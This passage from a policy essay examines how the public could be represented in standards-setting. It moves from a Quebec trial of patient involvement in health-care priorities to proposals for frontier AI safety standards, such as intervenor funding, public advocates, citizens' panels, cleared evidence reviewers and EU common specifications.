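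Involving patients added an average of $9,427 per community, or 17 per cent, to the cost of the process. About a third of that paid for patients' time, meals and travel, and 29 per cent paid for recruiting them. Reaching agreement took 10 per cent longer. Professionals in both groups were equally willing to use the chosen priorities, although a trial this small could have missed a difference.

The researchers had published the trial's design and aims in *Target for improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2011), which left them less room to pick a flattering outcome later. A 2017 systematic review, *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, called the trial the most rigorous study it found. But the trial covered only six communities and did not test whether patients received better care. The chosen priorities did go into the health centres' contracts with the regional authority,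 so the choice had some practical effect.

### What carries over to standards committees

The trial is good evidence that lay people can change experts' minds in a technical discussion, and that experts without lay input can miss something the affected public cares a lot about. The difference in outlook does not seem limited to one region. In *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, a 2023 study of heart care in Quebec, clinicians again cared more than patients about involving other health professionals and promoting healthy habits.

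The arrangements for involving patients may matter as much as their presence. Boivin and colleagues note that health bodies often put one or two patients on a committee chaired by professionals, without preparing them. In the trial, several patients attended together after a day's preparation. They were paid for their time and had a neutral moderator and the votes of a larger group to support them. A lone consumer delegate on a standards committee usually has few of these advantages. The trial tested these arrangements together, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

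The effect would probably be smaller where companies have money at stake. The health professionals did not risk losing sales by accepting patients' priorities, and putting prompt appointments first required no new product. A software company that accepts a stricter limit on errors may have to rebuild its system. The patients also chose from a finished list, whereas a standards delegate has to propose wording and defend it for years. The low extra cost is not a good estimate for standards work either, because it covers a process that took days.

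The patients also had a different claim to speak for others, because they resembled the people who used the service. The researchers chose them partly at random, with a mix of ages, incomes and states of health. Nobody had elected them, and they did not answer to an organisation. A standards body could recruit people in the same way to say which harms matter most, but it would still need someone with the time and skill to turn their answer into a requirement.

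### How success rates can mislead

The easiest way to count successes across many committees is to ask the participants. But consumer organisations that depend on grants have a reason to claim results, and companies that want to avoid stricter rules on participation have a reason to play down their influence. Even honest participants may not know why a draft changed. These problems limit both Büthe and Mattli's survey and the EU's evaluation of its standards system.

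Famous cases also give a misleading picture of who influences policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that historians of American policy often credit significant changes to advocacy groups, although business groups are far more numerous. The historians' accounts seem to contradict the studies of agency rules because they explain major changes that happened and leave out the proposals that business quietly stopped.

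Press reports can greatly overstate how often consumer delegates succeed. Suppose delegates take part in 200 projects and win a costly safeguard in ten of them. If journalists report eight of the wins and four of the defeats, readers will think that delegates win two thirds of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Press reports can also understate delegates' success, because nobody writes about a useful clause that everyone accepted at the first meeting. A random sample of projects would avoid both problems.

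Delegates also adjust their demands to what they think they can win. If a consumer group wants a ban on a dangerous heater but asks only for a larger warning label and gets it, the result is a complete success when measured by accepted proposals. A group that demands the ban and gets the same label appears to have failed, although its demand may have made the label look like a reasonable compromise. Standards writers make similar calculations. UL's engineers told Cheit they thought about "what they can get away with" before manufacturers would object. If a group wrote down what it wanted before negotiations began, researchers could compare that with its proposals.

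Counting is hardest when a subject never reaches a vote. UL and the gas laboratories never seriously considered refusing to certify a whole type of product, even though some of the laboratories' staff wanted to ban unvented gas heaters. The heater committee kept surface temperature on its agenda for over 20 years without apparent effect. The NFPA's grain committee postponed several controversial proposals in 1980 "for further study" and dismissed them five years later. A researcher who looked only at the comments on a published draft would miss most of this history.

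Even the Quebec trial began with a list that experts had shaped. Two doctors, two managers and an information specialist rated 801 possible quality indicators, mainly on whether existing systems could measure them and whether they suited Canadian primary care. Nine patients and 11 professionals then reviewed the shortlist, and their comments led to two additions. Patients in the trial could reorder the 37 priorities but couldn't choose one that the experts had removed.

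Comparing two bodies that deal with the same hazard can reveal some of these omissions. The oxygen sensor was already in use in Europe, and the CPSC wanted it, so it was easy to see that the American private standard left it out. If all the bodies leave out the same safeguard, researchers have to find out what affected people would have asked for.

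## Ways to represent the public in frontier AI safety standards

A missing safeguard may be especially hard to notice in a frontier AI standard, because only a few companies build the most capable models and three of them are setting up a standards body together. According to the July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, outside testers see a model before release only if its developer agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for that release alone. Some test results could be valuable to a foreign army, and a body with access to every company's unreleased models would attract spies.

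Tests also go out of date. Models soon score so high that a test can no longer distinguish them, and a certificate may apply to a version the company has since changed. A delegate who persuades a committee to adopt a strict pass mark may have to argue for it again within months.

The people at risk may have no connection with the AI developer. Austin points out that developers themselves warn of possible serious harm to people, even extinction. Someone who catches a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help might not be a customer, an employee or a citizen of the country where the standard was written. Most existing ways of representing the public were designed for people who are easier to identify.

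### Paying groups to take part

Since the 1980s, California has made utilities pay for some of the groups that argue against them. When a power company asks the state's utilities commission for higher prices, a group can intervene in the case, which lets it submit evidence and question witnesses. To claim compensation, the group must represent customers and show "significant financial hardship", which for an organisation means that each member has little money at stake compared with the cost of taking part. After the decision, the group must show that it made a "substantial contribution", for example because the commission adopted one of its arguments. The utility then pays the group's lawyers and experts at market rates and recovers the money from its customers.

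Awards total millions of dollars a year, and much of that goes to a few experienced organisations such as The Utility Reform Network. A state audit in 2013 found that the commission generally followed the law but often decided claims late. Each award comes with a written finding of what the group contributed, which is more than anyone publishes about a delegate to JTC 21. But the finding shows only that the commission agreed with the group, and the commission's own staff may have made the same argument.

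Two of California's conditions for funding would be a problem in frontier AI. Groups must represent customers, so one that speaks for potential victims of a pandemic would not qualify. Groups are also paid only if their arguments persuade, so a small charity would have to pay its experts for months or years without knowing whether it would be reimbursed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a scheme that fits better. A 1975 law let it fund people to take part in its rule-making, whether or not they were customers, if they could not afford to do so themselves, their interest would otherwise lack adequate representation, and the FTC needed to hear that interest to decide fairly. The law capped spending at $1 million a year, with at most a quarter going to those the rule would regulate.

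Business groups and their allies in Congress complained that the FTC was using the scheme to pay organisations that agreed with its staff. Funding ran out in the early 1980s, and Congress repealed the provision in 1994. Paying consumer groups could not make up for the loss of political support. The FTC's best-known proposal of that period, to restrict television advertising to children, failed in 1981 after Congress had limited the agency's powers.

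The complaint about friendly groups points to a real danger, because whoever chooses which groups to fund can favor those that agree with them. An AI company would have as much reason to do this as an agency. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only money from outside the industry should fund the writing of safety specifications, while companies pay for shared testing tools. It compares evaluators funded by the AI companies they evaluate to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose products they rated.

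A levy fixed by law would be a reasonable compromise, because a company that can't reduce its payment has little influence over the recipient. The sums would be small. If several organisations shared ten specialists, each costing $400,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $4 million a year, or about $670,000 for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. An independent panel could award the money for three years at a time, before anyone knew which side a group would take on a particular clause.

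In Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested giving more civil society experts individual grants through StandICT, an EU programme that pays people to take part in standards work. It also proposed a central hub to support them. A hub could track the committees' work and call in a virologist or a discrimination lawyer when a draft needed one, so each organisation would not have to hire its own.

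### A permanent public advocate

California also has a Public Advocates Office, with well over 100 staff, which argues for utility customers in the same cases. The governor appoints its director, and the law lets the office demand whatever information it needs from the companies. More than 40 American states have an official consumer advocate for utilities. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, studied Florida's and found that settlements it negotiated accounted for most of the value of the state's electricity price cuts. Utilities might have had to make some of those cuts anyway, but the advocate at least had the staff and documents to negotiate.

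The Investor Advocate, an office Congress created inside the SEC in 2010, is a closer model. The advocate examines how proposed rules would affect investors, including rules written by FINRA, and has a right to see FINRA's documents. The SEC must respond to the advocate's recommendations and cannot edit the advocate's reports before they go to Congress. An AI advocate with the same powers could read the test results behind a proposed standard and tell lawmakers if the committee ignored them.

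Germany has a similar body for ordinary standards work, a workplace safety commission called KAN. It brings together employers, unions, public authorities and accident insurers to comment on draft standards. It has permanent staff, so unions do not have to find a new expert for every draft. But employers are also members, so KAN speaks for workers only where employers and unions can agree.

A public advocate on frontier AI would have a harder job than one for utilities. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills and a reliable supply. The public's interests in AI conflict more often, since a restriction that makes a biological attack less likely may also keep a useful model from medical researchers. The advocate would need a mandate that specifies whose interests come first, or at least a duty to publish the disagreement. A government that wants faster AI development could also appoint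 an advocate who shares its view. A fixed term that does not coincide with elections, and dismissal only for misconduct, would reduce that risk.

In 1978, after years of business opposition, the House of Representatives voted 227 to 189 against a broader version of this idea, an agency that would have represented consumers before other federal agencies. The AI companies could appoint their own advocate without Congress, but they could also dismiss that advocate.

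### Votes and seats on the board

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests, divides votes among its members in a way that ISO 26000's equal categories did not. Members belong to an economic, environmental or social chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, half the votes go to members from richer countries and half to members from poorer ones. A timber company can't win by enrolling its employees, as the steel industry did at the NFPA, because new members dilute only the votes in their own chamber.

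This gives campaigners real power over the text, but Greenpeace International, an early supporter, left in 2018, complaining that the certificate did not reliably protect forests. A study of certified forests in Mexico found no measurable reduction in deforestation. Campaigners can vote a requirement into a standard, but the requirement's effect in practice depends on auditors and on whether the worst companies join.

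Voting classes would make that second problem worse in frontier AI. If a public class blocked a weak voluntary standard, the companies could publish their own text elsewhere. Deadlock would suit a company that preferred no standard. The votes would be much more useful if a regulator could impose a rule when the members failed to agree, as CPSC could with window blinds.

A public majority on the board, like FINRA's, avoids deadlock but leaves open who picks the public members. If the founders choose three eminent professors, those members may not represent the public. Outside organisations could nominate candidates instead, and the rules could bar members from working for an AI company or owning shares in one for several years before and after their appointment. This would exclude some good candidates, because much of the field's talent has worked for the labs. Losing them would matter less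 on the board than on the testing team, because board members mainly judge whether the engineers' advice answers the right question.

### Citizens' panels on acceptable risk

A panel of people chosen by lot has a better claim than a company's engineers to decide questions such as how much help with making a pathogen is too much, provided the panel gets good information and enough time.

NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to pay for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002. Experts answered the council's questions over several days, and members then debated matters such as whether a patient's age should affect priority. The council could only advise, and NICE used its reports in its written principles but did not always follow them. In 2006, most of the council supported making exceptions to save people in immediate danger of death, even at a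 very high cost. NICE declined to adopt this as a general rule because the money would have to come from other patients' care.

AI companies and governments have tried several versions of this.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them and later adopted one principle |
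| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | EU policy on AI | Recommendations to politicians |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people | Fraudulent online advertisements | A law making platforms verify advertisers |

Taiwan's assembly is the most likely to have changed practice, because a ministry organised it and the legislature passed a law within months. But the government was already under pressure to stop scams that used faked videos of celebrities, so the assembly may mainly have shown that strict measures were popular.

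In the Anthropic exercise, people proposed statements and voted on them online, with little of the discussion that makes a panel useful. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those the company had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the one trained on the company's, and was about as capable. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to its products' guidelines, which is a small but traceable change. None of the four exercises set a pass mark for a safety test.

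The Quebec patients changed what professionals chose after only a day's preparation, which weakens the objection that the public lacks expertise. The lack of information about risk is a harder problem. British safety regulators decided decades ago that an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 was the most that people living near a large industrial plant should have to tolerate. Engineers could estimate that risk for a chemical works from records of valve failures. A new AI model has no comparable record, and test results often leave out how uncertain they are, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

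A panel on frontier AI would therefore do better to decide how to act when the risk is unclear. It could say whether a company may release a model while its outside testers disagree, or how much delay another round of tests would justify. The standards body would have to publish the panel's answer and either adopt it or explain publicly why not.

Panels need not cause much delay. The Belgian one met over three weekends, and a standing panel could answer new questions as tests changed. The organiser's control over the question is a greater risk. If a company asks only whether its chatbot should be more polite or more direct, the result will look democratic without giving the public a say in the dangerous choices. An independent secretariat should draw up the agenda, and panel members should be able to add to it. A national panel also cannot speak for people abroad, although a pandemic would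 affect them too. Meta's forum shows that an organiser can recruit participants in several countries.

### Published drafts and reasons for refusal

Publishing each draft with the comments and the drafters' replies is the cheapest of these reforms. Such records made it possible to trace demands through the drafting of ISO 26000 and the European code of practice.

A requirement to give reasons has the most effect when someone can reject bad ones. In 1981, the US road safety agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not explained why it had abandoned the airbag option along with the belts. The agency had to reconsider, and it issued a new rule a year later. A court would have no obvious basis for making the AI companies' planned authority reconsider a poorly explained decision.

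Open comment periods can also be flooded with fake comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about repealing net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies had paid for millions that supported repeal, and a single student had generated 7.7 million that opposed it. AI makes it easier to write comments that all look different. A standards body can group comments by argument and answer each argument once, so that repeating an argument gives it no extra weight. Requiring anyone who comments for an organisation to say who pays for the work would also help.

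Companies will object that consultation takes time, and a frontier body that updates its tests every quarter can't hold a three-month enquiry for each update. It could instead publish an urgent change at once and let it expire after six months unless the body has answered public comments on it. Some test questions must stay secret, but the capability being tested, the pass mark and the reasons for choosing that mark can nearly always be public.

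### Cleared representatives who can see the evidence

If the important evidence is confidential, a delegate without access to it has to take the company's word. One answer is to vet a few people and let them read the evidence, as the EU does for research on the largest online platforms. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The regulator decides, but the platform can ask for changes if access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

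This would clearly improve on the access that frontier AI testers have, which depends on the company's goodwill. A tester who expects to need permission again for the next model has a reason to soften the report on this one.

Access to secret information may not be enough for representatives who can't freely consult the people they represent. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. After that, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. Dozens of special advocates have publicly called such hearings inherently unfair, partly because they can't ask the person who might know that the evidence is wrong.

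A consumer delegate who has read a classified report on a model's biological skills would be in the same position. Members of the organisation that sent the delegate might reasonably wonder whether the evidence or the company had persuaded the delegate. To reduce this doubt, the rules could entitle cleared representatives to publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the company's safety claim and whether they saw everything they asked for. A security officer could remove dangerous details but could not change the conclusion.

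Each additional public representative who reads confidential documents makes a leak more likely, so the number has to stay small, perhaps four or five for each standard. They could read the documents in a secure room and take no copies. Company employees can also leak the material, and many more of them see it. A small group is easier for industry to capture, because a few people who spend months with the same engineers may come to think like them. Rotating the representatives would help, but new ones would need training.

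### Letting a public authority write the standard

All of these proposals leave the drafting with a private body. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* presents a plan by Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, to move some of it to a second track that the European Commission would preside over. The existing committees would keep the standards that mainly make products work together or provide a minimum level of health and safety. The second track would produce common specifications for products where the interests of the people affected conflict directly with the provider's, or where the need to protect them is politically contested.

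The border between the two tracks would be hard to draw for frontier AI. Preventing a model from helping to make a weapon is a matter of health and safety, which suggests that the committee should write the standard, but how much risk to accept is politically contested, which suggests that the Commission should. Yeung and Shaw say that the criteria for choosing a track and the procedures for the second one need more work. Companies would certainly lobby over that choice, since it would decide who wrote the standard. One solution would be to split a standard, so that engineers write the test method and the Commission sets the pass mark.

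The AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications for general-purpose models too, but only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, for example on fundamental rights. The current request covers only high-risk systems, so the Commission would have to make a new one before it could adopt common specifications for frontier models.

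Yeung argued that the missed August 2025 deadline gave the European Commission an opportunity to step in on high-risk systems. The Commission told the ombudsman that it valued the consensus that industry and society reach through standards, and that it would reconsider common specifications only if it found the finished standards deficient. It cautiously accepted the committee's delay in the hope of a text that companies would support.

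The Commission has been much less reluctant elsewhere. In 2025, it proposed allowing common specifications under sixteen more directives and regulations, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency. The agency objected that the conditions were vague and did not explicitly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. It was also unclear to the agency whether the Commission would have to consult anyone at the preparatory stage, as it does before requesting a standard. According to the European Parliament's summary of the rules for gas appliances, common specifications are a last resort for urgent problems, and Parliament can send the Commission a detailed objection.

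Industry objects too. An open letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, urged the Commission to speed up the existing system instead. Its signatories had an interest in keeping the drafting in committees where companies have strong influence, but they were right that the Commission's assessments had contributed to the delays.

The Commission is not always faster, either. EU law required it to write common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, which carry medical risks but have no medical purpose. It adopted them in December 2022, after the legal deadline. Writing specifications for frontier AI would be harder, because the AI Office is short of people who can design the tests. It would probably borrow such people from the AI companies or their contractors.

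Having a public body draft the requirements does not by itself give the public a part in the work. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society, and national governments vote on the text. Those governments answer to voters, unlike standards committees, but they may also want to protect a national AI company. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a public benchmarking institute that would write more substantive standards on questions JTC 21 avoided. Such an institute could build up its own engineering staff over time, which the Commission cannot easily do for a single specification.

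### The reform of the European rules

The regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would change several of these arrangements. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duty of both European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by civil society, small firms, academics and public authorities. Including the national bodies matters because they hold the votes. The proposal would also give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law. It describes common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", so the Commission does not seem to want Yeung and Shaw's second track.

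Free access has already caused problems. Kommerskollegium notes that ISO and IEC, which sell their standards, are in court with the Commission, and that since March 2024 nobody has offered a harmonised standard based on their texts for citation. If the dispute continues, Europe may have to write more of its own standards. That would help ANEC and ETUC, which have firmer rights in Europe, but would also give them more drafts to follow.

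Two of the measures meant to save time could weaken the public's position. A company could use an interim document to support its claim of compliance while the full standard was still being written. If a committee issued such a document before the public enquiry, companies would build their products around it and resist later changes. The Commission also wants to make more use of technical specifications written outside the European standards bodies, under conditions and safeguards. Depending on those conditions, a text from the American companies' authority might one day gain legal weight in Europe without ANEC or ETUC having had a place in drafting it. Lawmakers could prevent this by accepting outside texts only if their authors had published drafts and answered comments.

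The proposal is now with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and both can amend it. The Commission had planned to present it alongside revised laws on product rules and market inspections, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. A separate proposal would extend common specifications to more product laws. Negotiators were already comparing positions on it in March, when they received the table attached to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Kommerskollegium had warned that settling the separate proposal before the wider reform could leave companies with inconsistent rules.

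In 2024, ANEC and BEUC demanded that the Commission be able to name additional civil society organisations in each request for a standard. Those organisations would get free and direct access to the work as long as they contributed actively. This would be particularly useful for frontier AI. For a standard on biological risks, for example, the Commission could admit a patients' organisation and a biosecurity institute, neither of which fits the Annex III categories. ANEC and BEUC would also let a European committee hand work to ISO or IEC only on certain conditions, such as automatic places there for the same organisations.
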